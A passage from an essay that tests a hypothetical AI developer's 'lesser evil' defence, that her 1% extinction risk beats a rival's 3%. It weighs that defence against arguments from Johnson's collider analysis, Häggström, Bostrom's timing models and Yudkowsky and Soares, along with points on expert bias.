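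None of this would help the developer much, because she has no treaty immunity and the prosecutor has charged her with a crime of her own. She could most plausibly use Gillmor's point about politics.

Johnson thought a court should be willing to decide such a case. He relied on a 1946 American decision, *Harris Stanley Coal*, in which a railway company sued to stop a mining company from removing the pillars that supported its mine tunnels, because the mountain above might slide on to the track. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a slide would kill people only if it happened at just the wrong moment. The appeal court reversed him and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That can't be literally true, because running a railway also puts lives at risk and the court didn't close it.

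The obvious alternative is to multiply the probability of disaster by the loss and compare the result with the benefits. Johnson showed how unreliable this can be, using the American judge Richard Posner's calculation for an older collider on Long Island. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years. He priced each life at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future lives, which put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He then subtracted $1.7 billion in costs and $500 million for the risk from $2.1 billion in benefits, which left a net loss of $100 million.

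Posner admitted that he had plucked the annual benefit of $250 million "out of the air". Johnson raised it to $350 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling, but including it only reduces the gain to about $950 million, which doesn't affect his point. When he counted every year of human life until the Sun destroys the Earth, he put the cost of extinction at nearly $4 septillion. He also noted that American negligence law awards no damages for death itself, which would suggest that a quick extinction costs nothing.

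The developer avoids part of this problem. Posner had to compare the end of the world with the value of particle physics, but the developer compares a 1% chance of the world ending with a 3% chance. Any value the jury puts on the human race appears on both sides and cancels out. The result still depends on her probabilities, though. If she guessed that her own risk was 1% and her rival's was 3%, the jury could just as reasonably guess the reverse, and would then convict her by the same arithmetic.

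Johnson suggested that judges who can't check the science should ask how likely the scientists are to be wrong. Their theory may be unsound, or they may have made mistakes in applying it. They may also be biased by group loyalty and wishful thinking, or have something to gain. Courts are quite good at investigating such biases and interests, since they can order people to hand over documents and answer questions.

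He applied this to the collider and was unimpressed by the physicists' record. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that the collider might. Physicists then said that any black holes would evaporate, until a leading expert questioned that too. By 2008 the safety case relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, but he did not think CERN's assurances were enough to settle the matter.

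An expert's estimate is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Johnson took a formula for this from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If *s* is the chance that the argument is sound, then

total risk = *s* × (risk if it is sound) + (1 − *s*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose the developer's safety argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and that her risk is 1% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her total risk is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, almost as high as her rival's. The jury would have to correct his figure in the same way, and it might rise by more than hers. But she probably knows less about his system than about her own, so her safety advantage would be much less certain than it seemed from the original figures.

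### Häggström's taxi

Häggström's essay opens with a passenger sharing a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that an AI company has even more reason to hold back from releasing a powerful new model, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake, and the company hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

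This argument is persuasive against a company that wants to sell a better product, but the developer isn't like a driver trying to save five minutes. Suppose a drunk man is about to seize the wheel and jump the bridge, with a 3% chance of killing everyone. A passenger who was sure of this might well tell the driver to jump first.

Häggström lists the thought that someone else will do it anyway among the reasons the companies behave as they do, but insists that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He thinks that, combined with commercial pressure, it resembles always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. That is a fair criticism of companies that would each stop if the others did. It doesn't answer the developer's case, because we have assumed that her rival will go ahead whatever she does.

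Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson would therefore apparently accept the developer's 1% even if she had no rival. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he warns against applying anyone's figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

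He puts the current risk in double figures, and thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release a system. In a criminal trial the prosecution would normally bear the burden of proof, so his argument seems better suited to a public body deciding whether to license her system than to a jury deciding whether to punish her.

### The cost of delay

The taxi passengers lose only five minutes if they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. At that rate, about 82 million people would die during a 482-day delay, which equals the expected deaths from the developer's 1% risk.

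His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

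This shows only that a small chance of a very long life can raise the average, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Few people would take that bet for themselves, and even fewer would take it for their children.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. If a successful launch would end nearly all of these deaths, a rough calculation suggests that waiting a year is worthwhile when it cuts a 20% risk to below about 19.4%, which seems achievable with a year's research. But if the risk is already 1%, a year's wait would have to cut it to about 0.25%. The argument for going ahead is therefore strongest for a developer whose risk really is low.

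Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, reject the choice between building it now and never building it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they point out that a superintelligence that goes wrong would kill the same sick people it was supposed to cure. They would prefer to speed up ordinary medical research, use AI designed only for that research, and preserve the brains of the dying until doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is speculative, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, but the other two are already under way. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

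The case against delay also depends on leaving out future generations, as Bostrom does on purpose. If humanity can expect another 100 billion descendants, the expected loss from the developer's 1% risk is about as many lives as 17 years of ordinary deaths. Bostrom warned readers that he had left out important factors and had not analysed the timing that would minimise extinction risk. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that people would quote the surgery comparison as an argument for speed and forget the assumptions. The reply was that the paper isolates one part of a complicated moral question, and its focus on existing people is not necessarily the right view overall (the paper's title includes "Existing People"). In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

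Häggström's word seems too strong for a paper with so many caveats. Deaths from disease count against waiting, and a jury that ignored them would be making the same kind of mistake as one that ignored the rival. But the developer would have trouble using those deaths in her defence. If her system has only a 10% chance of producing the cures, stopping would have to delay them by about 13 years before the expected loss reached 82 million lives.

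She also can't easily combine this argument with her original plea. If the rival will start tonight, her stopping would barely delay the cures, because his system would presumably find them if it didn't kill everyone. If there is no rival, people may die because of the delay, but she can no longer argue that her 1% risk is safer than his 3%.

### Missing options and interested judges

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching, and the developer compares her system with her rival's. Leaving out the other options can make a bad choice look like the better one. An electrical fault at CERN delayed the collider's first collisions by more than a year, and the laboratory then planned to start at half the machine's design energy. A comparison between running the collider at full energy and scrapping it would have left out the options of waiting and of starting at lower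 energy.

We have assumed that the developer had no time to do anything else. A real developer would have to explain, among other things, why she couldn't run a smaller system. If both companies could have been stopped, the jury should compare her 1% risk with zero, and she fails the test of proportion however careless her rival was.

She would also be offering the jury her own estimates, which again raises Coleridge's worry about people who judge their own necessity. Four physicists wrote a safety report on the Long Island collider, and according to Johnson three of them were planning experiments there. On one set of assumptions, they found that the chance of destroying the Earth was less than 1 in 5,000, and they called this a comfortable margin. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would have meant 1.2 million expected deaths. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticised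 the report, they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable.

They need not have been dishonest. Johnson worked through the choices of a physicist who privately doubts that a collider is safe. If he speaks out and the collider runs safely, his colleagues will laugh at him. If he gets the project cancelled, they will blame him, and he can never prove that he was right. If he keeps quiet and the world ends, he won't live to face the embarrassment. He does best if he supports the collider and it turns out to be safe. An engineer with shares in an AI company has the same reasons to keep quiet, and also a lot of money to lose.

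Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to have experts with no stake in the experiment check whether it met the limit. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, suggested using two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and one to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. The developer could have hired two such teams to assess her own system, and a jury would have good reason to take their figure more seriously than her own 1%. She could hardly have sent them into her rival's laboratory, so the 3% would probably still be her guess.
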